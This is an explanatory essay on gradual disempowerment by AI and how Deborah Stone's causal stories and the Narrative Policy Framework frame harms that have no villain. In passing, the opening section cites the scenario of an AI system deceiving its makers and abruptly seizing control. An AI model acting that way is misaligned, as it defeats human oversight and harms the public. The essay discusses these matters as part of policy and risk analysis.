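# Causal stories and policy narratives for AI harms that have no villain

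## Gradual disempowerment as a harm without a culprit

Gradual disempowerment is the slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents this as an alternative to the two dangers that most work on catastrophic AI risk had studied: deliberate misuse, such as an attack with a new biological weapon, and an AI system that deceives its makers and then abruptly seizes control. Both of those dangers have a culprit, whereas gradual disempowerment would come about through ordinary decisions by companies, governments and consumers, most of them sensible to the people making them.

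The lack of a culprit makes gradual disempowerment an awkward subject for politics, because campaigns, laws and lawsuits tend to start from an account of who did what to whom. Political scientists' theories of such accounts include Deborah Stone's theory of causal stories, which sorts harms by whether anyone meant them, and the Narrative Policy Framework, a research programme that studies policy arguments as stories with heroes, villains and victims. It is an open question whether a harm with no villain can prompt political action at all, and what people gain or distort when they supply a villain.

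### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, states and cultures broadly deliver what people want, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, since a firm needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. This dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and it is harder to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

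"Gradual Disempowerment" uses a cup of coffee as its example for the economy. A customer can buy one because farmers, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, keep a long supply chain going, and because the customer also earns money by doing useful work. If that paid work disappears, the customer can no longer buy the coffee and loses a small influence over what the economy produces. States have also depended on people. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictatorship needs human police, who may refuse an order. Culture has had a looser safeguard. Ideas spread through people, so a belief that badly damaged the communities holding it tended to disappear when those communities failed.

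Earlier machines did not break this dependence because they took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate and why. AI may come to do both. Institutions could then carry on without needing the people they are supposed to serve, perhaps more efficiently than before. The deliberate controls would also weaken, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer with a ready supply of AI labour.

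The outcome could be mild or terrible. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may grow richer, but they have less and less say in economic and political decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

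Gradual disempowerment does not depend on ill will. A company that insists on human review of every important decision will be slower and costlier than a rival that doesn't, and investors will prefer the rival. A government that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning may fall behind one that hands more over to machines. Those who hold out eventually lose their place to those who automate, so a manager who refuses has more effect on who automates than on whether automation happens. The AI systems need not scheme either, since each may do exactly what its user asks.

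People in this account do act on purpose. AI companies resist some regulation to protect future profits, states race each other in research for strategic advantage, and some people who have close relationships with AI companions try to reduce the stigma. What none of them has to intend is the sum of it all. (Whether that clears them of blame is disputed.)

### Automation, taxes and the state

In one part of the gradual disempowerment thesis, firms automate, so wages provide less tax revenue, and the state then has less reason to answer to its citizens.

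Competition drives automation, and existing rules strengthen the incentive. Human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards, social contributions and income tax, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Expectations speed up automation further, because once an occupation looks likely to be automated, firms and individuals have less reason to invest in the skills for it, which makes replacing human workers more necessary when the time comes.

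Most governments rely heavily on their citizens for revenue, so they have to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If AI systems do a large part of the work, more government revenue will come from the profits those systems generate, and governments will be able to neglect their citizens more easily. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded this way to a rentier state, which depends on external income such as oil revenue. In rentier states, citizens who pay little tax engage less in politics, and rulers can use the income to keep the loyalty of elites and the army.

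The obvious remedy is to tax AI and distribute the money to the public, and Kulveit and colleagues include progressive taxation of AI revenues among their proposals. But they also warn that redistribution would turn an economic problem into a political one, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for its revenue.

This last link is the least secure of the three. An established democracy would enter the transition with elections, courts and parties already in place, and these might outlast the tax base they developed with. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that democratic procedures could survive in form but lose their meaning. That is possible, but the comparison with oil states does not show whether it would happen.

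The first two links are easier to measure, at least roughly, through labour's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues put the American share at around 60 per cent of gross domestic product and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. Recent figures look much lower. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), wages and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929.

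Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, because the 49.6 per cent covers employees only. Some broader measures add what the self-employed earn by their work, as the International Labour Organization does in the series behind Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives another figure for the same quarter, 53.0 per cent, for the output of nonfarm businesses alone, which is also a record low in a series that starts in 1947.

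The American labour share is falling, but this is weak evidence that AI is the reason. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001, after decades in which the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent. Today's AI systems did not exist then. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) describes a dispute among economists over how much of the long decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how business income is recorded. The share can also fall without wages falling, if profits grow faster than wages. The labour share also doesn't measure whether governments have become less attentive to their citizens.

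### Structural harm, accident and misuse

AI policy started with categories that poorly fit harms produced by many people, each responding to incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses the technology unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in ways its designers did not intend. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm and on a single agent, either a malicious user to deter or an engineer who should have taken more care. On either view, changing that agent's behaviour would considerably reduce the risk.

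Structural harm comes from the incentives and interactions of many actors, none of whom controls the whole. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose testing for it by imagining that one agent behaved differently and asking whether the danger would change. In structural cases it stays about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set the snow moving. Their historical example is the railway system of 1914. On one prominent but still debated interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause the First World War, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

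The automation chain passes this test fairly clearly. If one insurer refused to replace its claims staff with AI, its competitors would still replace theirs, and the government's tax base would be about the same ten years later.

Real events seldom fit just one causal story, though. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its brittle vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its rivals, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show that incentives can lie behind an apparent accident. The same death can be blamed on faulty software,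 reckless engineers or competition, with some truth in each account, and the account people accept will affect what they ask for next.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, later turned the distinction into a formal classification, rating six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including intent, the number of agents involved and whether the path to harm is linear. Chin rated cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as intentional, single-agent and linear. Gradual loss of control, for which Chin's worked pathway follows the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment*, was rated unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear. Environmental and geopolitical risks were also rated unintentional, but only gradual loss of control was rated multi-agent, a label for harms whose cause nobody can trace to a single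 agent.

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, but they do illustrate a practical difficulty. With a biological weapon, regulators can try to restrict the dangerous capability at its source. The source of gradual disempowerment is AI that is good at many kinds of work, which most people want, so much of the protection has to come later, in how societies adapt to the technology and support the people it displaces.

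Chin's historical parallel is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and rebounded in under half an hour and almost $1 trillion in market value briefly vanished. Investigators found that a large sell order set off the crash and that high-frequency trading programs then sold too. But trading had shifted over several years to fast, interacting algorithms, and without that shift one order would hardly have mattered. The parallel is imperfect because prices recovered quickly and nobody lost any lasting influence.

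### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, which treats technology as a force that develops by its own logic and forces society to follow. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jedlička argues, every feedback loop makes matters worse. Citizens who lose wages become weaker and then lose political ground, and nothing counteracts the decline. The scenario leaves little room for strikes, new parties, revolts or countries that choose a different path.

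History partly supports this objection. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. People have already resisted AI, through actions ranging from hunger strikes to the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike for protective rules. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which resistance to anticipated AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development. Forecasts of disempowerment could then help prevent it.

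Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but doubt that this would be enough, because companies that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion, and because AI could help states predict and suppress unrest. The historical record also supports their critic, Jedlička, only in part. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual path for an extended period before any eruption. The critique therefore weakens the prediction of a smooth path more than the account of the incentives behind it. Competition can push steadily in one direction while politics pushes back, and the strength of political resistance will depend partly on how people understand what is happening to them. On layoffs, Jedlička remarks that the true cause matters less than who or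 what the public holds responsible.

### From a bad condition to a policy problem

Political scientists distinguish a condition from a problem. A condition is a state of affairs, however miserable, that people put up with or think nobody is responsible for changing. It becomes a policy problem once people believe that someone could and should do something about it. People may see a flood as a condition if they blame the weather, but see an equally deep flood as a problem if they blame neglected drains.

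A labour share of 49.6 per cent is a condition, which becomes a problem when somebody attributes it to a cause that people could change. Rival explanations call for different responses: stronger unions if bargaining power is to blame, a tax on automation if machines are, and possibly nothing if the decline is largely an accounting artefact. Gradual disempowerment is harder to turn into a problem than most conditions because much of the harm still lies ahead, growth may hide it as it happens, and each contributing decision looks reasonable. Yet Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that structural risks call for norms and institutions that require, among other things, a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, and the means to monitor and punish breaches.

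Progress from condition to remedy can stall at several points, so political traction here means progress in any of three areas. Public attention means people notice the harm and talk about it, which shows up in news coverage, surveys of what worries them and what politicians choose to discuss. Support for a remedy means people favour a particular response, such as the progressive tax on AI revenues or a rule that humans must oversee critical decisions. An adopted measure is a law, regulation, treaty or other binding commitment that an authority has put in place.

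Public attention, support for a policy and its adoption do not always occur together. Newspapers may cover a worry for a year without anyone agreeing on a response, a majority may back a tax that no legislature passes, and legislators may adopt a technical rule that hardly anyone outside the industry has heard of. Adopted policies may also fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get round a limit grows with the economic value it sacrifices, and because countries without limits may end up with the most powerful economies.

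## Stone's causal stories and where gradual disempowerment fits

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989), the American political scientist Deborah Stone described how people turn a condition into a policy problem. She developed the idea in the chapter "Causes" of her textbook *Policy Paradox*. A causal story, in Stone's sense, is an account of how a harm came about that also settles who, if anyone, is responsible for it.

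Stone argues that people in politics look for causes partly to understand the world and partly to assign responsibility. She was arguing against the view that analysts find the cause of a problem and officials then remove it. Most harms have many causes. A child's asthma may be partly caused by a nearby power station, a damp flat, a parent who smokes and an inherited weakness. A doctor can take all of these seriously, but an electricity company, a landlord and a tenants' group will each prefer some explanations to others, because the cause that people accept will affect who has to pay. Evidence limits which causes they can plausibly blame, but it rarely leaves only one.

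People attribute some events to nature, where things happen without anyone willing them, and others to human choice, where it makes sense to ask about motives and demand that people act differently. In much political argument about causes, people try to move a harm from one category to the other.

### Four types of cause

Stone sorts causal stories by whether the action behind the harm was purposeful and whether anyone intended the consequences. The table shows the combinations. Its cigarette and school examples come from *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of an open textbook on public administration.

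| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Unguided action** | *Mechanical cause:* a machine performs as designed and harms people | *Accidental cause:* an earthquake strikes, or a machine runs amok |
| **Purposeful action** | *Intentional cause:* a cigarette maker keeps selling after seeing evidence that its product is harmful | *Inadvertent cause:* a law meant to close gaps in school achievement leads teachers to teach to the test |

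Accidents include whatever a culture attributes to fate, such as storms, droughts and some illnesses. Inadvertent causes include ignorance and carelessness, as well as the side effects of well-meant policies. Examples are an employer who forgets to repair a guard rail and a person who eats badly without knowing the risks. Intentional causes include assault, conspiracies, and government programmes that achieve what their designers wanted at somebody else's expense.

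Mechanical cause, the least intuitive of the four, covers cases where somebody wanted a certain result but the action that produced it was automatic. The action may be performed by a machine, or by people who carry out another person's will without exercising their own, such as an official who applies a rule to the letter. Arguments about mechanical causes therefore tend to be about how much freedom the intermediary had, as when the official blames the rule and critics reply that the official could have bent it.

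Machines appear in two boxes of the table, mechanical cause and accident. When a machine does harm while working as designed, responsibility falls on whoever designed it or set it to work. When a machine runs amok, it is closer to an earthquake, because nobody chose what it did. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to run amok, so their role in it is closer to mechanical cause than to accident.

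### Causes that nobody controls

Some harms fit none of the four boxes well, and for these Stone adds complex cause, in three varieties.

In a complex system, many parts interact in ways no one can fully anticipate. Stone draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents in nuclear power stations and similar technologies are in a sense normal. Several small failures combine in ways the operators can't see, though none would have done much damage alone.

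Institutional causes lie in large, long-lived organisations with fixed habits and incentives. Stone's example is the military, which routinely buys weapons that cost far more than planned. The armed services want the most advanced equipment, and a low estimate helps them get a programme started. Contractors have similar reasons to estimate low, so replacing one general or supplier would not change the pattern.

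Historical causes are patterns that reproduce themselves. People with the power to end a harm benefit from the arrangements that produce it, and they influence who succeeds them. The people who suffer don't press for change, since they may depend on the same arrangements for their living or may not believe change is possible.

Political scientists like explanations of this kind, but Stone thinks they are of little use in practical politics because they offer no single place where someone could take control and no plausible candidate to accept responsibility. In argument they often work like claims that the harm was an accident. If no identifiable actor controls the whole, nobody can have intended the result, and everyone involved can claim a kind of innocence. Harm that comes entirely from human decisions may then be treated politically as if it were a natural event.

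### One oil spill and several causes

Stone uses the Deepwater Horizon disaster to show how a single event can move between types. On 20 April 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed eleven workers, and the well leaked for 87 days. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

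About two weeks later the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, suggested that the explosion might have been an act of God, the purest form of accident. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, had failed to close off the well, and Stone's scheme also counts that kind of machine failure as an accident. In July a technician from the rig testified that managers had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically, so that false alarms would not wake the crew. An alarm silenced on purpose is a mechanical cause, much like the switched-off brake in the Uber crash. Workers had also misread a pressure test that should have revealed the faulty seal, which is a clear case of inadvertence.

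The presidential commission that investigated the disaster brought the story closer to intent. It reported in January 2011 that many of the companies' riskier decisions had saved them time and money, though it left open whether that was why they made them. In 2014 a federal judge went further and ruled that BP had acted with gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which exposed the company to much larger fines.

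The commission also told a complex story. It traced the blowout to failings across the industry and to a regulator that collected revenue from drilling while also policing its safety. The government then split that regulator into separate agencies. Identifying an institutional cause did lead to reform here, which doesn't fit well with Stone's general claim. But other conditions also favoured reform. Eleven people had died in a disaster that began on a known date, 20 April, the public could watch the oil escaping on live video, and people could blame BP while officials reorganised the regulator. Gradual disempowerment may never produce a comparable event that can be tied to a single day.

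### How accusers and the accused use causal stories

People accused of causing a harm do best with a story of accident, which leaves nobody to punish, while their accusers do best with a story of intent, in which someone knowingly caused the harm. Both sides fall back on mechanical and inadvertent causes. A company that can no longer claim an explosion was bad luck may admit to an honest mistake, and a campaigner who can't prove malice may settle for alleging carelessness.

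*Policy Paradox* describes several moves in this contest. An accuser can show that a supposed accident resulted from human decisions, as the reformer Crystal Eastman did for workplace injuries in the early twentieth century. A bolder accuser claims that the actor secretly wanted the harm. Where that is implausible, it may be enough to argue that the harm was a calculated risk, meaning that the actor knew the odds and accepted them. Statistics can support this argument. Nobody can predict which worker a machine will injure, but if an employer knows that it injures roughly one operator in a thousand every year, each injury starts to look like a consequence the employer chose to accept.

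Defenders of the status quo can use a complex causal story to argue that nobody is to blame. Reformers can partly offset this by accepting the same story and arguing that the causes are so entangled that only a large change in policy will address them.

Besides assigning blame, Stone writes, causal stories can protect or challenge an existing social order. They can also create alliances among people who discover that they are victims of the same cause. Translators, insurance clerks and lorry drivers, for example, may have little in common until someone persuades them that automation threatens them all. Causal stories also give power to whoever can offer the fix. If people lose influence because AI systems are poorly understood, money and authority should go to AI researchers, but if the reason is workers' weak bargaining power, unions have the better claim. People with a favourite solution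 therefore have a motive to promote the cause that calls for it, which is a reason to check their account, though not to reject it.

Legislators can write a causal story into law. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, describe North Carolina's proposed House Bill 934, which covers errors made when doctors, lawyers or other professionals rely on AI. The bill would make the professional alone responsible to the client and shield the company that developed the AI product. One could as easily blame such an error on a fault in the product. The bill would decide who is responsible before any error occurs, and clients, professionals and developers would all adjust their behaviour accordingly.

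Stone expects a causal story to do better when its backers hold prominent positions and have access to the media, when it fits widely held values and the national mood, and when its remedy involves no radical redistribution of wealth or power. The last condition is a problem for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenues progressively, which would redistribute wealth, and most ways of keeping citizens influential would leave someone else with less power.

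### Gradual disempowerment told five ways

The chain from automation to lost taxes to a less responsive state can serve as a test of Stone's typology, because people can tell it as any of her types of causal story without changing the events.

The accident story treats the arrival of AI as a natural event. Technology advances, some jobs disappear, and tax revenue falls with them. Nobody is responsible, so the appropriate response is government relief, as after a flood, in the form of retraining and income support. A similar view is already common among officials. One member of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state on AI, told Gaikwad and colleagues that it made no difference whether people liked AI because "it's coming either way".

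A mechanical version of the story starts with rules and targets. Payroll taxes make people expensive to employ, investors reward a smaller wage bill, and managers and purchasing software respond accordingly. Responsibility then falls mainly on the legislators and company boards who wrote the rules, and the remedy is to rewrite them, for instance by taxing automated work as heavily as human work. This story fits gradual disempowerment only partly, because although boards did intend to cut the wage bill, there is little reason to think that they or anyone else designed the rules to make governments less attentive to citizens.

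In the inadvertent version, firms wanted lower costs and governments wanted growth, and neither noticed that a state's dependence on taxpayers had been keeping it responsive to them. Firms and governments were careless, so they bear only mild responsibility. They need better information, through forecasts, monitoring of the labour share, and a duty to study the effects on public revenue before automating a large service.

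The chain becomes an intentional harm only if somebody wants it. The obvious candidates are AI developers and their investors, who would profit from replacing workers and might use the proceeds to keep governments from interfering. The remedies are those used against wrongdoers, such as fines, liability for damages and the break-up of companies. The original thesis partly supports this version, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to turn their gains from automation into political influence. But companies can want profit and influence without wanting the public to lose control of its institutions, and the thesis explicitly does not depend on a coordinated attempt to seize power.

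In the complex-cause version of the story, the harm comes from the combined choices of firms, governments and consumers, each responding to the others. Responsibility is spread across everyone, with no one in particular to blame. The remedy is a large change in how economies and states work, perhaps across many countries at once, and the thesis offers little that a politician could take up. Kulveit and colleagues make some proposals but also state that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

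Complex cause, the last of these versions, fits the thesis best. Chin rated gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, which is close to a definition of complex cause, and Jedlička, though critical of the thesis, summarises it as a "systemic drift" in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests. All three of Stone's varieties are present. Economy, state and culture interact as a complex system, competition between firms and between states creates the institutional incentives, and companies maintain their advantage by turning wealth into political influence, as in a historical cause. Gradual disempowerment could proceed with every part working, which matters for politics because investigators would have no wreckage to examine, as they do when something breaks in Perrow's nuclear accidents.

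The links in the chain can be of different types, however. The decision to replace a department's staff is deliberate, and the people who make it know those jobs will go. The effect on tax revenue is a side effect that a finance ministry could calculate. Only the final step, in which the state loses interest in its citizens, has no responsible party. Campaigners may therefore find it easier to win an argument about one link than about the whole chain.

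### What North Carolina did with different harms

If Stone is right about complex causes, governments should respond more forcefully to AI harms with an identifiable wrongdoer than to harms without one. Gaikwad and colleagues offer some evidence from 49 policy documents from 19 American states, 31 of them about North Carolina, and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's council. For each harm in the North Carolina documents, they recorded how far the state had gone towards a remedy.

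AI-generated sexual images of identifiable minors were at one end. A law already in force makes it a felony to make, distribute or possess them. It also allows people to sue over realistic AI-made private images of themselves and to seek a court order to have the images destroyed. AI safety incidents came lower. A Senate bill would require developers to report them to the attorney general within 72 hours, but legislators have not passed it. The state's 2026 plan recommends that a person make the final decision when AI is used in deciding who receives public benefits, but it doesn't give applicants a new way to complain. Unequal access to AI and the displacement of workers were at the other end. The plan offers programmes such as training for these, but no individual right to complaint or correction.

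Worker displacement is the item on that list closest to gradual disempowerment, and it received one of the weakest responses. But Gaikwad and colleagues don't attribute the differences in response to intent alone or to the presence of an identifiable actor alone. The agency that uses AI to decide on benefits is easy to identify, yet the protections there are only advisory, and the Senate bill regulates developers without accusing them of meaning harm. Existing law may also explain the pattern, since legislators could extend criminal law to sexual images but had no comparable law against displacement to amend. Naming an offender doesn't guarantee success either, since neither the Senate bill nor House Bill 934, which would let victims of deepfakes sue, has moved since 2025. The pattern is consistent with Stone's theory, but it comes from a single state and can't show that the causal stories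 produced the responses.

### Do warnings turn carelessness into intent?

Stone's definition of intentional cause is wider than the everyday one. It covers people who set out to do harm and people who act with full knowledge of what will follow. Cigarette makers presumably did not want their customers to fall ill, but they count as an intentional cause because they saw the evidence and kept selling.

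Since *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, AI developers have had access to a detailed description of how their products could deprive the public of its influence. A critic could say that harm which was inadvertent before then is now intentional. The argument has some force, because people can no longer call a side effect unforeseen once others have described it in print, but it faces several objections.

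Full knowledge is a demanding standard. Evidence about tobacco came from studies of smokers who were already ill, whereas the evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly an argument about the future, and Jedlička and others dispute it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe the risk as substantial but do not claim certainty. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that many American states have drawn on, a person acts knowingly when practically certain of the result, and recklessly when consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Stone's table has no box for recklessness, although her "calculated risk" comes close. Recklessness describes a developer who has read the warning, finds it credible and carries on better than either carelessness or intent does. The developer could still reply that the benefits of AI justify the risk, and the dispute would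 then be about values as much as causes.

Developers can also argue that their own conduct makes no difference, because a rival would replace any company that withdrew. A cigarette maker could have said the same, since most of its customers would have switched brands, but few people would accept that excuse. The argument seems to bear more on the remedy, which has to bind every firm in the market, than on whether a firm deserves blame for its share. The tobacco comparison is weaker when it comes to victims. Tobacco's accusers could identify sick smokers and connect their illnesses to a product. A citizen whose government has become slightly less attentive would struggle to connect that to any particular AI system.

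Ministers, investors, employers and ordinary users can also read the warnings that developers read, and most of them continue as before. If reading a warning is enough to make someone a culprit, there are a great many culprits, and the cause is still complex. Stone's two questions are about purpose and intention, while complexity is about control, so a harm can be fully foreseen even when nobody controls it.

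The case for intent is much stronger for a particular act. Suppose a company knows of the warning and pays lobbyists to defeat a tax meant to keep the public's share of AI revenue from shrinking. The lobbying is purposeful, the company alone chose it, and the tax's defeat is the result it wanted. An accuser could call that intentional without showing that anyone planned the decline of human influence.

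Published warnings therefore move developers from innocent inadvertence towards intent, most plausibly as far as calculated risk, and stronger evidence would move them further. Warnings can also help the defence, because a company accused of recklessness could point to the published admission that nobody has a plausible plan and present the whole process as unstoppable, which returns it to the category of accidents. Companies may also decide it is safer not to study the question if their findings will count against them later.

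### Criticisms and later uses of the typology

Stone's theory predicts that people in a dispute will take strong positions, with accusers alleging intent and the accused pleading accident. Angstadt (2020), in *Applying Stone in a Western Landscape*, studied a dispute in Montana, where conservationists are assembling a large grassland reserve in ranching country. Angstadt used newspaper articles and web documents to reconstruct how each party explained the degradation of the land. Parties who stood to lose from a fight over blame seemed to choose more neutral causal stories than the theory predicts. The study is a preliminary look at one dispute, but the same reasoning applies to AI. A government that wants AI companies to invest, or a researcher who needs their cooperation, has a reason to talk about incentives and avoid accusations. When someone gives a neutral account of gradual disempowerment,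 readers therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether it accurately describes a complex cause or is just tactful.

Stone's typology can make the link between a type of cause and a type of policy seem tighter than it is. *Measles, Media and Memory* traces how two American newspapers explained measles after a vaccine became available. Reporters at first treated the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they blamed inadvertent causes, such as parents who did not understand vaccination and politicians who cut programmes without realising that disease would spread. In the most recent phase they wrote about people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Stone associates inadvertent causes with liberal explanations and intentional causes with conservative ones, so by her account the coverage became more conservative. Vaccination policy moved the other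 way, with a larger federal role and state policies that gave local authorities more power to require vaccination. The typology helps readers interpret arguments but does not measure their effects, which the political scientist Shanto Iyengar studied in experiments with television news.

The boundaries between Stone's categories are also unclear. *Developing Causal Stories* classifies Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018 as a mechanical cause because officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system, but Stone's own table treats a malfunctioning machine as an accident. AI makes this boundary harder to draw. Stone's mechanical causes are things without a will of their own that people have designed, programmed or trained to produce certain results. Developers do train AI systems, but training can also produce behaviour that nobody intended, so the same system may be a mechanical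 cause at one time and an accidental cause at another. An AI system that pursued its own aims would strain the scheme further, because the machine would then be the purposeful actor.

Another limitation is that Stone pictures a contest between organised parties telling competing stories. Gaikwad and colleagues observe that some harms never enter this contest because the people affected do not sit on the relevant committees or appear as witnesses. One council member in North Carolina reported hearing from vendors more often than from constituents. Such exclusion is an acute problem for gradual disempowerment, because many of its victims would be people living decades from now, and those already affected may not recognise a lost job or an unanswered letter to a ministry as part of anything larger.

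Some later researchers have narrowed the concept. *One Health in the public mind*, a study of how people explain diseases that pass from animals to humans, treats the villain and the victim as the causal story, and the hero and the solution as the way forward. This makes causal stories easier to count but leaves out much of what Stone described. An accident has victims but no villain, and a complex cause may have thousands of contributors whom nobody would call villains.

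## Heroes, villains and victims in the Narrative Policy Framework

Stone's typology includes no method for measuring political arguments, and the Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) grew out of a dispute about whether they can be measured at all. Around 2000, interpretive scholars of policymaking held that each political story is unique, because its meaning depends on who tells it, to whom and when. Their opponents wanted clear concepts and hypotheses that evidence could refute. According to *The Narrative Policy Framework* (Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, 2018), the NPF's founders named it in 2010 and meant it to bridge the two camps. The founders accept that stories shape what people take a policy problem to be, but think researchers can break stories into parts, count the parts and test their effects.

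Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, set out five assumptions behind this work, which they state openly but seldom test:

- Facts exist whatever people think of them, but policy depends on how people interpret them. A falling labour share is a fact, while calling it theft or progress is an interpretation.
- Interpretations vary within limits, because people rely on ideologies and group loyalties they already have.
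- Policy stories have the same kinds of parts whatever their subject, so researchers can compare a story about guns with one about vaccines.
- Stories operate on individuals, on groups and on whole cultures at the same time.
- People think and communicate mainly through stories. NPF researchers call this model of the person *homo narrans*, the storytelling human.

The last assumption matters most for gradual disempowerment. If people reason mainly through stories, a harm that makes a poor story is at a disadvantage before anyone has weighed the evidence for it.

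Researchers study policy narratives at the level of individuals, groups and cultures. At the micro level, they run survey experiments to see whether a story changes a reader's opinions. At the meso level, they analyse the speeches, websites and social media posts of organised groups, such as unions and AI companies arguing over a tax on automation. The macro level covers the long-lived stories of institutions and cultures, such as the general belief that new machines always create new jobs. The macro level is the least developed, and nearly all the evidence about villains comes from the other two.

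### Does a policy narrative need a villain?

NPF researchers usually look for four elements in a narrative. The setting is the story's context, including laws, economic conditions and whatever evidence the narrator mentions. The main characters are victims who suffer the harm, villains who cause it and heroes who promise to end it. Some researchers add others, such as allies and beneficiaries. The plot connects the characters to each other and to the setting over time, and often assigns blame. The moral is usually a policy, though it can be a general call to action.

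A text doesn't need all of these to count as a policy narrative. The usual minimum, given by both Jones et al. and Shanahan et al., is one character and some reference to a policy or public issue. The character doesn't have to be a villain, so "Hundreds of pensioners will lose their bus under the council's plan" would qualify with a victim alone.

NPF researchers have sometimes required more of a policy narrative. Jones wrote in *Cultural Characters and Climate Change* that a policy narrative has a villain who harms a victim and a hero who offers a solution, and that without a solution it is only critique or argument. Many researchers now count the narrative elements in a text to measure its "narrativity", so a text without a villain is still a narrative but scores slightly lower.

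Characters in a policy narrative don't have to be people. Smith-Walter, Fritz and O'Doherty (2022), in *Sanctuary Cities, Focusing Events, and the Solidarity Shift*, studied the American dispute over "sanctuary" cities and states, which limit their cooperation with federal deportation efforts. They counted pieces of legislation among the heroes, and the economy and the US Constitution among the victims. Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, found that Angela Merkel, Boris Johnson and Scott Morrison cast the pandemic itself as the villain in speeches about COVID-19.

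Under these rules, an account of gradual disempowerment can easily be a policy narrative, with citizens as its victims and perhaps competition as its villain. But a villain such as a pandemic isn't a culprit, since people can fight a virus but can't hold it accountable through fines or elections. The definition also leaves open whether a story with an impersonal villain, or none, is as persuasive as one about a wrongdoer.

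### Measuring the devil shift

Rivals in a long political conflict tend to think their opponents more malicious and more powerful than they really are. Paul Sabatier and two colleagues named this the devil shift in 1987. NPF researchers later turned it into a score for texts, based on the number of heroes (H) and villains (V):

(H − V) / (H + V)

The score runs from −1, when a text has villains but no heroes, to +1, when it has heroes but no villains. A leaflet with one hero and three villains scores −0.5. Researchers call a negative score a devil shift and a positive one an angel shift.

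In the sanctuary study, Smith-Walter and colleagues drew a random sample of 164 documents published between 2010 and 2017 by newspapers and organisations involved in the dispute. Coders recorded each document's position on sanctuary policies and every hero, villain and victim in it. The 64 documents that supported sanctuary policies had an average score of −0.08, close to balance. The 66 that opposed them averaged −0.50, with about five villains each, most often sanctuary jurisdictions, undocumented immigrants and criminals. Supporting documents had more victims, with an average of 4.6 compared with 2.4 in opposing documents.

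The choice of villain can matter as much as the devil shift score. Smith-Walter and colleagues describe earlier research on the killing of Kathryn Steinle in San Francisco in 2015, for which police arrested an undocumented immigrant. The main villain was the accused man in stories on the right-wing site Breitbart, but President Obama in speeches by House Republicans, which also included the public as victims alongside Steinle. Both sets of stories had a devil shift of about −0.6, but only the speeches presented the killing as a failure of national policy.

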